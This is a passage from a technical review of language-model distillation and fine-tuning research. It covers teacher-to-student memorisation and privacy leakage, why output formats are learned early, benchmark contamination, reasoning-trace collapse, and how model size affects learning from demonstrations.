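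The student mostly recalled texts that were easy to memorise. It recalled 706 web texts, and the teacher and the baseline both recalled 676 of these as well. Such shared texts tend to be repetitive, compress well and be ones the models already predict well. The teacher had memorised 1,955 texts that the baseline had not, and the student inherited only 18 of them. Inheritance was more common in the OLMo-2 and Qwen-3 students. Texts that only the teacher and student had memorised made up 13% of the OLMo-2 student's recalled texts and 27% of the Qwen-3 student's.

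Borkar and colleagues attribute the baseline's extra recall to the hard target. They looked at 696 texts that the teacher and baseline recalled but the student did not. The baseline gave the correct tokens a high probability even though its distributions were more spread out than the teacher's. They interpret this as a small model being forced to fit text it could not really predict. The student's distributions were also spread out, but it gave the correct tokens less probability. This pattern fits the argument about single continuations in the previous section. However, they observed it after training, and another of their experiments counts against the hard target as a full explanation.

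### Hard distillation also reduced recall

In that experiment, the teacher received the first 50 tokens of each text and wrote the next 206. A third 1.4-billion-parameter model then trained on the resulting texts with ordinary hard targets. This hard-distilled student recalled 0.07% of the original texts, the same rate as the soft-distilled student. Hard targets alone therefore cannot explain why the baseline recalled 0.17%.

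Much of the reduction must come from the teacher's rewriting. The teacher reproduced the tested part of the original in only 3,327 of the million texts, so for nearly all the others the hard-distilled student never saw the wording being tested. The student may have memorised many of the teacher's own sentences, but the test would not count those.

Missing wording may not fully explain the student's lower recall. On those 3,327 texts, where the student's training data did include the original continuation, the student recalled 723 and the baseline 1,372. However, the baseline's count pools three training runs, so it is larger than a single run's would be.

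The soft-distilled student did inherit fewer of the texts that only the teacher had memorised, with 18 against the hard-distilled student's 50, a ratio the paper gives as 2.7. The difference matters if one of those texts contains someone's address, but it is only 32 texts in a million.

Hard distillation had the opposite effect in machine translation. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained large teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs in five translation directions. They trained smaller students on the teachers' translations, and baselines the same size as the students on the original translations. The students reproduced 3.4% more of the original translations than the baselines did.

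Part of this could be because the students were better translators than the baselines. A source sentence tightly constrains its translation, so a better translator should match the reference more often even without memorising it. Skill doesn't explain the results on the paper's other measure, extractive memorisation, in which a model produces the complete translation after seeing at most three-quarters of the source sentence. One model, shown only the Polish for "Trinidad and Tobago representation", wrote "Trinidad and Tobago national football team". Among the translations that each model reproduced, the share memorised in this way was 57% higher for students than for baselines.

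The students had seen only the 18.4% of original translations that their teachers reproduced exactly. This is still far more than the 0.33% of web texts that the Pythia teacher reproduced, and the difference may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. When a teacher repeats much of its training data, hard distillation passes that data on to the student. Dankers and Raunak briefly fine-tuned the teacher on high-quality examples before it wrote the translations, which lowered extractive memorisation in the students by about 24% on average, although the effect varied a lot between languages. They did not test soft distillation, so their result concerns the source of the text and does not show what effect softer targets would have had.

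### Larger models recall more

Larger models recall more of their fine-tuning data verbatim than small ones do, so "small models memorise" does not refer to verbatim recall here. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on the same data for one epoch. They excluded texts that a model could complete before fine-tuning. Recall grew with the number of parameters $N$, scaling between $N^{0.39}$ and $N^{0.83}$ depending on the data, so the largest model recalled roughly 4 to 16 times as many texts as the smallest. It also recalled 93 to 95% of the texts that the smallest one did.

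The complaint about small models must therefore be about template learning or rule carry-over, and verbatim recall rates cannot show whether softer targets reduce either. For example, a model could stop reciting its training examples and still put every answer in a box.

The distillation figures from Borkar and colleagues are also limited because the training data were web and encyclopaedia text, not instructions with answers. The kind of text makes a large difference. In Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith's experiments, the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia recalled 0.015% of web texts after one pass, but 4.1% of texts from WildChat, a collection of conversations with chatbots. They attribute much of the recall in chats and emails to duplicated and templated text. In the chat data, the memorised sequences shared far more phrases with the rest of the training set than other sequences that were equally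 easy to learn. A training set full of stock phrases encourages both verbatim recall and template learning, though the two are distinct.

### Soft labels can carry facts the student never saw

Soft targets can also transmit memorised information, including facts about examples absent from the student's data. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained teachers on random inputs with random labels, which the teachers could learn only by memorising them. They then trained each student on the teacher's soft labels for some of the examples and tested it on the rest.

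In the simplest case, the teacher is a linear classifier with two classes and $d$ weights, and its logit is a weighted sum of the $d$ input values. The inputs and teacher logit for one example give the student one linear equation in the teacher's $d$ unknown weights. With $d$ such examples, the student can solve for all the weights and so compute the teacher's output for every possible input. Hard labels give only the class of each example, and since the classes are random, one example's label carries no information about another's.

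A teacher of this kind can memorise up to about $2d$ random labels. With $d$ at 1,600, a student that saw 80% of the teacher's examples got at least 99% of the remaining 20% right once the teacher had memorised about 2,000 labels. At that point the student had seen about 1,600 examples, one for each weight.

Some of the effect seen in linear classifiers also appeared in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each assigned to one of 1,000 random classes. Students with the same architecture trained on 20%, 50% or 80% of the data at a temperature of 20. They correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the held-out sequences, respectively, compared with 0.1% expected from guessing.

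The leakage depended strongly on temperature. In another experiment, small transformers learned to add two numbers modulo 113, and Behrens and Zdeborová stopped some teachers early, after they had memorised the training sums but before they had learned to add. At a temperature of 10, these teachers' soft targets kept students from generalising. Students given enough of the teacher's training sums recovered the rest of them, but did no better than the teacher on sums it had never seen. At 0.1, where soft labels are almost hard, the teacher no longer influenced the result, and students with enough data learned to add on their own.

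Borkar and colleagues found that higher temperatures reduced recall, which need not contradict Behrens and Zdeborová's findings. Borkar's group measured whether a student reproduces its own training text, and a flatter target puts less weight on the exact tokens. Behrens and Zdeborová measured how much the student learns about the teacher, and much of that information lies in the small probabilities that a high temperature raises. Leakage fell when they set the smallest values in each soft label to zero, so the common practice of storing only the top few tokens may limit it. In their main experiments, the student was as large as the teacher, unlike when developers distil into a small model.

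Privacy researchers have found related leaks in more realistic settings. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can sometimes tell from a student model whether an example was in the teacher's training set, even if nobody queried the teacher on that example.

In *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*, Zhang, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025) tested six distillation methods on instructions with answers, which the web-text experiments left out. They trained teachers on half of a data set and students on the other half. For 11.35% of the samples they examined, the student reproduced as many tokens of the teacher's private text as the teacher did, although some of those tokens may have been easy to guess. All six methods leaked information about which examples the teacher was trained on, and hard distillation was among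 those that leaked the most. Smaller students leaked less but were also worse at the tasks.

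## Output format: why it is learned first and when that does harm

A model can pick up a template within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, before it has learned much of the skill needed to produce the answers. If each of 5,000 worked solutions ends with a boxed answer, all 5,000 train the model to box its answers, but perhaps only three involve the area of a trapezium.

### Why shared features come first

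In *Coherent Gradients*, Chatterjee (2020) proposed an explanation for neural networks in general. Similar examples have similar gradients, so the average gradient is strongest in the directions where examples reinforce one another, and training changes the network most in those directions.

An idealised case shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the gradient of each example has a format part $f$, the same for every example, and a content part $c_i$, which is at right angles to $f$ and to the content parts of all other examples. If every content part has length $\lVert c\rVert$, the sum over $n$ examples is

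$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}(f+c_i) = nf + \sum_{i=1}^{n}c_i, \qquad \lVert nf\rVert = n\lVert f\rVert, \qquad \Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i\Big\rVert = \sqrt{n}\,\lVert c\rVert$$

The format part of the update grows in proportion to the number of examples, while the content part grows only with the square root of that number. In a batch of 64 examples, the format part becomes 64 times as long and the content part 8 times as long. Even if the content part of a single example were five times as long as the format part, the format part of the update would still be larger, by 64 to 40.

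Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, analyse a linear model with four training examples. Each example has one input feature of its own and one that all four share. In the average gradient, the component for the shared feature's weight is 1 and the component for each other weight is 1/4, so the model fits the data mostly through the shared feature. They also show that the loss falls $m$ times as fast when $m$ examples have identical gradients as when their gradients are all at right angles to each other.

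Format loses this advantage once the model has learned it. Under a hard target, the gradient on the demonstrated token's logit is $p-1$, where $p$ is the probability the model assigns to that token. As the probability of a box marker rises from 0.05 to 0.99, its gradient shrinks from −0.95 to −0.01. From then on, most of the gradient comes from tokens that the model still predicts badly, which are mostly content. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) lists "the tyranny of easy tokens" among the failures of SFT, but on this account the phrase describes the start of training better than the end.

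Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that when most examples have negligible gradients, the remaining few dominate the average gradient and the network starts to overfit. If the same holds for tokens, training for many more epochs after the model has learned the format would encourage verbatim recall.

Real gradients are less tidy than this. Worked answers share procedures as well as layout, such as carrying a digit or converting units, and the gradients for those add up too. Otherwise a model could hardly learn a skill from examples. But the wording and position of a procedure vary between answers, so its gradients probably align less well than those of a fixed marker. Alignment across whole examples can also be weak. Chatterjee and Zielinski estimated how many of 50,000 images benefit, on average, when ResNet-50, an image classifier, takes a training step that fits one of them. The number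 peaked at about 40.

The prompt template also affects how closely gradients align. *Prompt-Robust Language Models* (2026) compared gradients from different templates in two Llama models and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.54, where 1 would mean the same direction. Averaging the gradients cancelled 18 to 20% of their magnitude, so varying the prompts somewhat reduces how strongly training fits the model to any one template.

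### Separating format from content by shuffling

*Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, the 2022 paper behind the "True" or "False" example, measured how much of a gradient concerns format. The researchers fine-tuned mT5 XXL, a Google model with 13 billion parameters, on RTE, a task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then computed gradients on the same inputs with shuffled labels. Shuffling breaks the link between question and answer but keeps the format, so the resulting gradient mostly reflects format learning.

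The cosine similarity between the shuffled and ordinary gradients was close to 1 at the start of training and fell to about 0.2 by step 400. After 500 steps, the model responded to more than 99% of requests for a German translation with "True" or "False". RTE is an extreme case because every answer is one of two words, so a model that has learned those words has learned the whole format. Long worked answers have far more content, so their format gradient may never dominate as completely.

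The same researchers developed ProMoT, which uses the order of learning to keep the format out of the model. It first freezes the model and trains only a soft prompt, a short series of trainable vectors placed in front of the input. The soft prompt has too few parameters to learn the whole task, so it mostly learns the format. ProMoT then freezes the soft prompt and trains the model with it attached. Because the prompt already produces the format, the format tokens contribute little gradient to the model's training. Developers keep the prompt for the original task and remove it for everything else.

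| mT5 XXL | RTE (accuracy) | TriviaQA, one example in the prompt (exact match) | XSum summaries, one example in the prompt (Rouge-2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 47.7 | 17.6 | 6.4 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 92.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| ProMoT, soft prompt attached for RTE and removed for the other two tests | 92.8 | 17.6 | 7.0 |

When the soft prompt and the model were trained together, the TriviaQA score fell to 0.75, so the two stages had to be separate. Even then, the soft prompt did not absorb everything harmful. After ProMoT training on English-to-French translation, scores for German and Romanian rose well above those of the untuned model, but the summarisation score fell from 6.4 to 1.5.

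These results are relevant to the claim about hard targets because ProMoT does not change the target or the data. Whether the model kept its ability to answer trivia questions or lost nearly all of it depended on where training stored the format.

Shuffling can also separate boilerplate tokens from reasoning tokens. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Disentangling Reasoning Tokens and Boilerplate Tokens For Language Model Fine-tuning*, using demonstrations of tool use, in which a model calls software functions to meet a request. They took 1% of the data, paired each request with the response to a different one, and briefly tuned a model on the mismatched pairs. The tuned model predicted some tokens, such as "Action:" or "I should call", better than the original model did. They classed these tokens as boilerplate, because they had to be predictable without the right request, and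 classed the rest as reasoning.

The division sometimes split a single name. In the function name "smart_phones_for_amazon_api_v2", only "smart_phones" counted as reasoning, probably because many other function names share the rest.

They then trained with more weight on whichever group had the higher loss, usually the reasoning tokens. On Nexus, a tool-use test outside the training data, Llama-3-8B scored 14.0 after ordinary SFT and 27.8 with this weighting. On T-eval, another such test, its score rose from 67.0 to 71.8. Using hand-written patterns to pick out the format gave only 12.4 on Nexus, since patterns miss stock phrases. This method also kept the hard targets and changed only the token weights.

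### How much a soft target can protect

A teacher's soft targets do little to slow format learning if the teacher wrote the demonstrations. A teacher that boxes every answer is nearly certain of the box marker at the point where it belongs. If the teacher gives the marker a probability of 0.99 and the student starts at 0.10, the gradient on the marker's logit is −0.90 with the hard target and −0.89 with the soft one. Raising the temperature would not change the final probabilities of a student that matches the teacher. Soft targets could help more if the demonstrations came from another source, since a teacher that formats answers differently might give the marker a low probability.

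Anchored soft targets, which use the student's own starting distribution, work differently. The SoFT method of Jing and colleagues sets a floor $\tau$ for the demonstrated token and picks the target closest to the starting distribution $\pi_0$ that meets it. If the starting model already gives the token at least that probability, the target is simply $\pi_0$ and the gradient at the start of training is zero. Otherwise, the target is a mixture:

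$$q = a\,\delta + (1-a)\,\pi_0, \qquad a = \frac{\tau - \pi_0(y)}{1-\pi_0(y)}$$

where $y$ is the demonstrated token and $\delta$ is its one-hot vector. With a floor of 0.7 and a starting probability of 0.10, $a$ is 2/3. The gradient starts at −0.60 and vanishes when the marker reaches 0.7. The alternatives keep a combined probability of 0.30, in their original proportions, where the teacher's soft target would leave them 0.01.

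Output length and word choice suggest that anchoring preserves more of a model's original format. In tests with 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, SoFT kept the average response length closer to the starting model's than SFT did on 15 of 16 benchmark comparisons. Its token frequencies also stayed closer. However, preserving the format does not guarantee that a model keeps its abilities. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with another method, which penalises changes to the parameters, had token frequencies even closer to the original but failed more of the problems that the starting model could solve.

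Anchoring is limited because its formula applies the same floor to format and content, which slows the learning of both. If the floor is above one half, the demonstrated token still becomes the most likely one, so a model that always writes its most likely token would keep using the format for prompts like those in training.

### Ten examples

Learning the output format can also raise scores sharply, although it has mostly done harm in the cases so far. In *The Emperor's New Reasoning*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a pretrained maths model, on ten worked answers written by an instruction-tuned version of the same model. For each benchmark, they drew problems from a matching part of a larger collection and trained for 20 epochs. They repeated the experiment with the ten answers damaged in various ways.

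| The ten training examples | MATH-500 | College Math | Average of five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.2 | 21.6 | 37.76 |
| Correct worked answers | 81.2 | 47.9 | 64.04 |
| Worked answers with wrong results | 79.2 | 44.6 | 62.58 |
| Steps out of order | 69.8 | 21.8 | 52.36 |
| Garbled text | 64.4 | 28.2 | 51.62 |
| Mismatched solutions | 48.4 | 45.1 | 46.74 |
| Final answers only | 16.8 | 8.4 | 8.30 |

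A model can't learn university mathematics from ten problems, especially when the answers are wrong, so it must have been able to solve many of the test problems before the tuning. The demonstrations got it to write its solutions in a form that the scoring program accepted. Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from format alignment, not better reasoning.

Their evidence that fine-tuning releases existing ability is strong, but it does not show that content was irrelevant. Compared with correct answers, garbling the text lowered the score by 12 points and mismatching the solutions lowered it by 17. Mismatching also left the MATH-500 score below the starting model's. Even wrong results may lower scores more than the table suggests. In five repeat runs with correct answers, the average on GSM8K was 89.9, well above the 84.2 used to calculate the 64.04. If the repeat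 runs are used for the four benchmarks they covered, the drop from wrong results is about 2.6 points.

The conclusion also depends on a broad meaning of "format", which Yang and colleagues use for the whole step-by-step solution, counting only the boxed result as the answer. But writing out steps also affects the answer a language model reaches, because each step becomes part of the context for the next. The model tuned on bare answers learned a format too, and its average fell to 8.3, far below where it started. It probably still had the ability but could not use it in a format that left no room for steps.

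### Does more data or a bigger model change the result?

The gradient account predicts that gains from format should come early and then level off. Yang and colleagues found this pattern when they varied the number of examples from each of several problem sets. The starting model averaged about 38 over four benchmarks. The average was 62.4 with 2 examples per set, 65.3 with 10, and 64.2 with 2,500.

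They interpret this plateau as a limit on what format imitation can achieve. However, the teacher itself averaged only 66.8, so a student learning from its answers had little room to improve after the first ten examples. A plateau just below the teacher's score cannot show whether more data from a better source would have taught the model new skills. (Ten examples from some stronger teachers made this student worse than before, but that has to do with the fit between the two models' styles.)

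The comparison of models shows big differences, and size does not explain them well. These scores are averages over six benchmarks, before and after tuning on the same ten answers:

| Model | Before | After ten examples | Developer's instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.1 | 46.9 | 57.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.5 | 57.3 | 61.0 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 9.9 | 10.2 | 37.8 |
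| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.6 | 11.2 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.6 | 56.2 | 60.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 15.0 | 16.7 | 41.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 59.2 | 59.2 | 63.9 |

The smallest Qwen model gained 23 points, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B gained fewer than 2. Yang and colleagues suggest that weak models lack the capacity to use the format and that strong ones have little left to gain. Some models may instead never have learned the format. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored exactly the same before and after training on four of the six benchmarks, which suggests that the training barely affected its output. The researchers also switched from full fine-tuning to LoRA for models above 7 billion parameters, so the training method changed along with the size. Reporting how often each model used the format would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

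### Leaked benchmarks and low baselines

The Qwen models may have gained so much because they had seen the test problems during pretraining. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested this by giving models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model in the ten-example experiment, reproduced the rest of the problem word for word 54.6% of the time and correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. The Qwen model completed none of the problems from LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark.

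Some of the gain on MATH-500 from ten examples was therefore probably recall of published solutions. Wu and colleagues did not test the other four benchmarks that Yang and colleagues averaged. The gains on those were about as large, between 23 and 31 points, which could mean either that leakage made little difference or that those benchmarks had leaked too.

Wu and colleagues also found that the starting score depends heavily on the prompt. Putting problems into Qwen's official chat template, the standard layout for conversations, substantially lowered the scores of the pretrained models, which had not been trained on conversations in that layout. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from later reinforcement learning only restored the performance it had without the template. The baseline in the ten-example study also varies, with the untuned model scoring 21.6 on College Math in one comparison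 and 37.5 in another.

A clean test needs problems that cannot have leaked into the training data. Wu and colleagues built such a set, RandomCalculation, by generating arithmetic expressions of up to 20 steps from random numbers and operations. Qwen's accuracy on these fell as the number of steps grew, as one would expect from a model that has to calculate. Tuning on ten worked answers and testing on such expressions would show how much of the gain comes from skills the model already had and how much from answers it had memorised.

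### When the format leaves out the reasoning

The collapse to 8.3 after training on bare answers has a counterpart in reasoning models. These models are trained to write a chain of thought, or reasoning trace, between two special markers before they answer. Ordinary fine-tuning data seldom include such traces, so the model learns to skip them.

In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four open reasoning models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on chemistry questions. Each demonstration had an explanation and an answer but no marked reasoning trace. They counted a trace as valid if it was complete, not empty and clearly separate from the answer, whether or not its reasoning was good.

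Two of the models, Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, stopped producing valid traces on chemistry questions, but their accuracy rose to between 50 and 57%, so the tuning would have looked successful from accuracy alone. The damage showed on GSM8K maths problems. When Qwen3-8B was tuned with its standard training format, only 60% of its responses still had a valid trace, and its accuracy fell to 80%. Accuracy was 98% on responses with a valid trace, which implies about 53% on the others.

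This gap suggests that the model had stopped reasoning on many problems it could have solved, though it may also have kept its traces for the easier ones. Twist and colleagues had another model judge a small sample of the remaining traces and found them about as correct as those from before the tuning.

Small details of the format made a large difference. One version of the training data had an empty reasoning block before each answer, and another left it out. Llama-R1-8B, a Llama model trained on traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, still produced valid traces on 71% of chemistry questions after training with the empty block, but on none after training without it. Qwen3-8B did better on maths without the block, and the default format was not the safer choice for either model.

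An empty block is a very pure case of a shared feature, because its tokens are identical in every example. Twist and colleagues tried leaving those tokens out of the loss, so that training did not directly teach the model to write an empty trace. The remaining tokens still had hard targets, but three of the four models kept most of their traces on maths and code. On the new task, however, Qwen3-8B's accuracy peaked at 44 to 47% with this method, compared with 55% after training on traces written by GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model. The GPT-5-mini traces worked worst for Olmo-3-7B, which afterwards produced valid traces on only 22% of GSM8K problems.

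### Telling a format failure from a loss of ability

Most benchmarks report a single score, which drops whether a model can no longer solve a problem or gives the right answer in the wrong format. Scoring the same outputs twice separates these two failures. A strict score counts an answer only if it is right and in the requested format, while a lenient score counts a right answer in any form. For example, the remainder that Tang and colleagues' model wrote as a capital R fails the strict test but passes the lenient one.

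The second part of the test changes the requested format but keeps the problems the same. Suppose a developer tunes three copies of a model, each on a different set of boxed maths answers, then asks each copy for boxed answers and, separately, for answers written in words. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Model | Box requested: strict | Box requested: lenient | Words requested: strict | Words requested: lenient |
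|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 60% | 54% | 60% |
| Copy A | 61% | 61% | 55% | 60% |
| Copy B | 78% | 79% | 12% | 77% |
| Copy C | 44% | 45% | 40% | 45% |

Copy A has learned to use the box and little else. Its score would rise by 21 points on a benchmark that accepts only boxed answers, although its lenient score has hardly moved. Copy B has become much better at maths but boxes its answers even when the user asks for words. A researcher who saw only the strict score for words would conclude that fine-tuning had ruined it. Copy C scores slightly higher than the starting model on the strict boxed test, but it solves fewer problems in either format, so it has lost ability.

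Lenient scoring can mark a response correct even when its reasoning is wrong. Wu and colleagues matched only the final number, and report that Llama got a competition problem right through faulty reasoning. For short numerical answers, it helps to read a sample of the responses or use problems whose answers are hard to reach by chance.

Lenient scoring can also underestimate a model's ability when the format has replaced the work that leads to the answer. The model tuned on bare answers would do badly on both scores, and so would a model that answers "True" to a trivia question, because the right answer appears nowhere in the output. The tester then has to restore the missing format by asking for steps, putting a worked example in the prompt or writing the first words of the solution. If accuracy returns to the starting model's level, the ability was still there. Otherwise, the model may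 have lost the skill or may not have followed the request.

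## What a small model can and cannot learn from demonstrations

The third step of the claim is that a small model learns little beyond the format. Some small models do fail this way, but others learn a great deal, and parameter count explains only part of the difference.

### Size, ability and trainable weights

A model's parameter count limits how complicated a procedure it can store. Its ability before fine-tuning also depends on its pretraining, so models of similar size can start with very different abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang et al., 2026) tested two pretrained models of nearly the same size on MATH-500. Qwen3-1.7B solved 58.9% of the problems, while the older Qwen2.5-1.5B solved only 3.9%. The older model wrote about 29,000 tokens per answer, close to the limit, so it may often have failed to finish. InternLM2.5-20B, with more than ten times as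 many parameters as either, solved 53.7%.

The number of weights that fine-tuning changes is separate from the size of the model. If a developer tunes a 70-billion-parameter model with LoRA matrices equal to 1% of its size, training adjusts 700 million weights, fewer than half as many as full fine-tuning of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Training so few weights limits how far fine-tuning can change the large model, but the model still uses everything it learned in pretraining to produce its answers.

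A model has low capacity for a set of demonstrations if training cannot reach any weights that would let it carry out the demonstrated procedure reliably. One failed training run does not show this, because the model may be able to represent the procedure but unable to learn it from the examples it was given. In that case, more examples or simpler ones should help.

### How the loss falls without the procedure

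A model that cannot carry out a procedure can still get much better at predicting text that describes it. Suppose a solution has 300 tokens, of which 30 are results that the model could predict only by doing the maths and 270 are phrasing and layout. At the start, each result adds 3 to the loss and each of the other tokens adds 1, for a total of 360. If training cuts the loss on phrasing and layout to 0.2 per token and does not change the loss on the results, the total falls by 60%, to 144, even though the model is no better at maths.

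Models learn response length in a similar way. If the solutions average 5,000 tokens, the marker that ends a response appears at one position in 5,000. A model that can recognise a finished solution learns to put the marker there. If a model can't do this and has no other cue, it minimises its loss by giving the marker a probability of about 1 in 5,000 at every position. Its answers will then have roughly the right average length but stop at arbitrary points.

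The blog post *When Better Reasoning Traces Hurt* describes a small experiment of this kind. Qwen2.5-72B solved about 1,700 GSM8K problems in several styles, and pretrained students were tuned on each set. One style was plain prose, and another put every fact and calculation on its own labelled line (F1, F2, C1, C2). The labelled solutions gave a much lower training loss because a model that has seen F1 can easily predict F2. But the 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 33.3% after training on them, the same as before training, compared with 49.7% after training on plain prose.

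Size alone does not explain that failure, since the labelled style also lowered a 3-billion-parameter student's score from 74.0% to 70.0%. Size may have affected which of the more ordinary styles worked best. Solutions that restated the problem and checked the answer worked slightly worse than plain prose for the smallest student and slightly better for the two larger ones, but these differences were only 2 or 3 points and each score comes from a single run.

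Soft targets leave the same shortcut open, because the teacher's probabilities cover phrasing and layout too.

### One set of demonstrations, four sizes

Ren and colleagues ran the clearest test of how model size matters. They trained four pretrained Qwen3 models on the same 20,480 maths problems, each paired with a long chain of thought from Qwen3-32B that reached the right answer. They used ordinary hard targets and made eight passes over the data. The table gives percentage scores before and after training, with answer length in the last row.

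| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 5.7 → 5.0 | 11.0 → 30.7 | 12.0 → 47.7 | 14.7 → 66.0 |
| MATH-500 | 58.9 → 56.2 | 70.8 → 86.2 | 76.8 → 90.1 | 77.8 → 95.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 9.1 → 7.0 | 20.6 → 24.4 | 29.1 → 31.0 | 37.5 → 55.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 14.3 → 9.4 | 14.6 → 37.9 | 37.5 → 48.5 | 41.8 → 63.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 22.0 → 33.7 | 35.5 → 64.8 | 55.2 → 69.5 | 61.8 → 74.4 |
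| IFEval (following instructions) | 35.0 → 33.7 | 49.2 → 47.7 | 54.8 → 56.6 | 64.2 → 68.9 |
| Tokens per MATH-500 answer | 1,700 → 16,800 | 1,200 → 7,600 | 900 → 6,600 | 1,100 → 5,300 |

The 14B model improved on every test, including those far from maths, while the 1.7B model got worse on five of the six. The smaller model still gained 12 points on MMLU-Pro and 18 on HaluEval, a test of spotting false statements, so Ren and colleagues overstate the case when they describe its gains as marginal or negative on all benchmarks. Some of the HaluEval gain may come from learning the answer format. HaluEval answers are yes or no, and the model's starting score of 41.8% was below chance, so it had probably often failed to give a usable answer.

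All four models began to write much longer answers early in training. The 14B model's MATH-500 answers peaked at about 23,000 tokens and then shrank to 5,300. The 1.7B model's answers peaked at about 25,000 tokens and were still at 16,800 when training ended. On AIME, its answers averaged 30,000 tokens with a limit of 32,768, so most must have reached the limit. On one number theory problem, it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the limit.

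Its low scores therefore reflect both a failure to solve problems and a failure to stop. A second run helps separate the two. Ren and colleagues removed the chains of thought from the same data and kept only the short final solutions. The 1.7B model then scored higher on all six tests in the table than after training on the long chains, and its GPQA-Diamond score rose to 27.1%, nearly double the starting model's. But its MATH-500 score was 59.5%, barely above where it started, so training on short solutions avoided the damage done by the long chains without making the model much better at maths.

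To find the tokens that the small model had failed to learn, the researchers also compared the probabilities that the tuned 14B and 1.7B models gave to each token in 11 long training responses. The larger model did better on 89% of tokens, and its biggest advantages were often on words such as "therefore", "alternatively" and "wait". The researchers interpret this as a sign that the small model had learned local calculation reasonably well but not when to change approach or check a result. That fits the looping, since a model can learn that "wait" is common without learning where it belongs. However, the evidence is thin because the comparison covers only 11 responses and has no figures from before training, when the larger model may already have predicted these words better.

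The larger Qwen3 models also started out more able, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of size from that of initial ability. InternLM2.5-20B gives some evidence about each, because it is larger than the 1.7B Qwen3 model but started with a lower score on MATH-500. Training on the same long chains raised that score from 53.7% to 80.3%, so a low starting score did not prevent it from learning. But its extra parameters did not make up for whatever its pretraining lacked, and it still finished behind the 4B Qwen3 model on both maths tests.

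### Shorter chains, weaker teachers and mixtures

If long chains of thought are too hard for a small model, easier demonstrations should teach it more. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, tested this on 7,500 maths problems with instruction-tuned students. They compared long chains from QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, with short ones from Qwen2.5-32B. Separately, they compared solutions by a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions by a 3-billion-parameter one. These are average scores on five maths benchmarks for most of the students:

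| Student | Long chains | Short chains | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
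| Llama-3.1-8B | 35.2 | 31.5 | 25.6 | 25.1 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better with short chains, and larger ones with long chains. Only the three smallest students did better with the weaker teacher. The researchers used LoRA for students above 14 billion parameters and full fine-tuning for smaller ones. This difference cannot have caused the change in which chain length worked better between 3 and 7 billion parameters, because students of both sizes received full fine-tuning.

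Some of the gaps are too small to rely on. AIME has 30 problems, and two of them account for 1.3 points of the 3.1-point gap for Qwen2.5-3B. The scores show that the small students learned less from long chains than from short ones, but not that training on long chains made them worse than the starting model. The long and short chains also came from different teachers, so they differed in style as well as length.

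Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training in maths, lost much less performance from long chains of thought than the general model of the same size. Small models that had only been through pretraining lost more than their instruction-tuned versions. Li and colleagues suspect that limited knowledge of the subject is a key cause of these losses.

The small students could still learn from some long reasoning if most of their data was simpler. With one long chain for every four short ones, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 45.9, better than with either kind alone, and Llama-3.2-3B averaged 35.1. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8 and 34.7. After training on the mixed chains, the models' answers averaged about 1,250 tokens, compared with 3,400 after training on long chains and 580 after short ones, and still included some changes of approach. These results count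 against a strict limit on what a 3-billion-parameter model can represent. But one in five was the best of the shares the researchers tried on these same benchmarks, so the gain may be somewhat overstated.

### Longer and worse, then better

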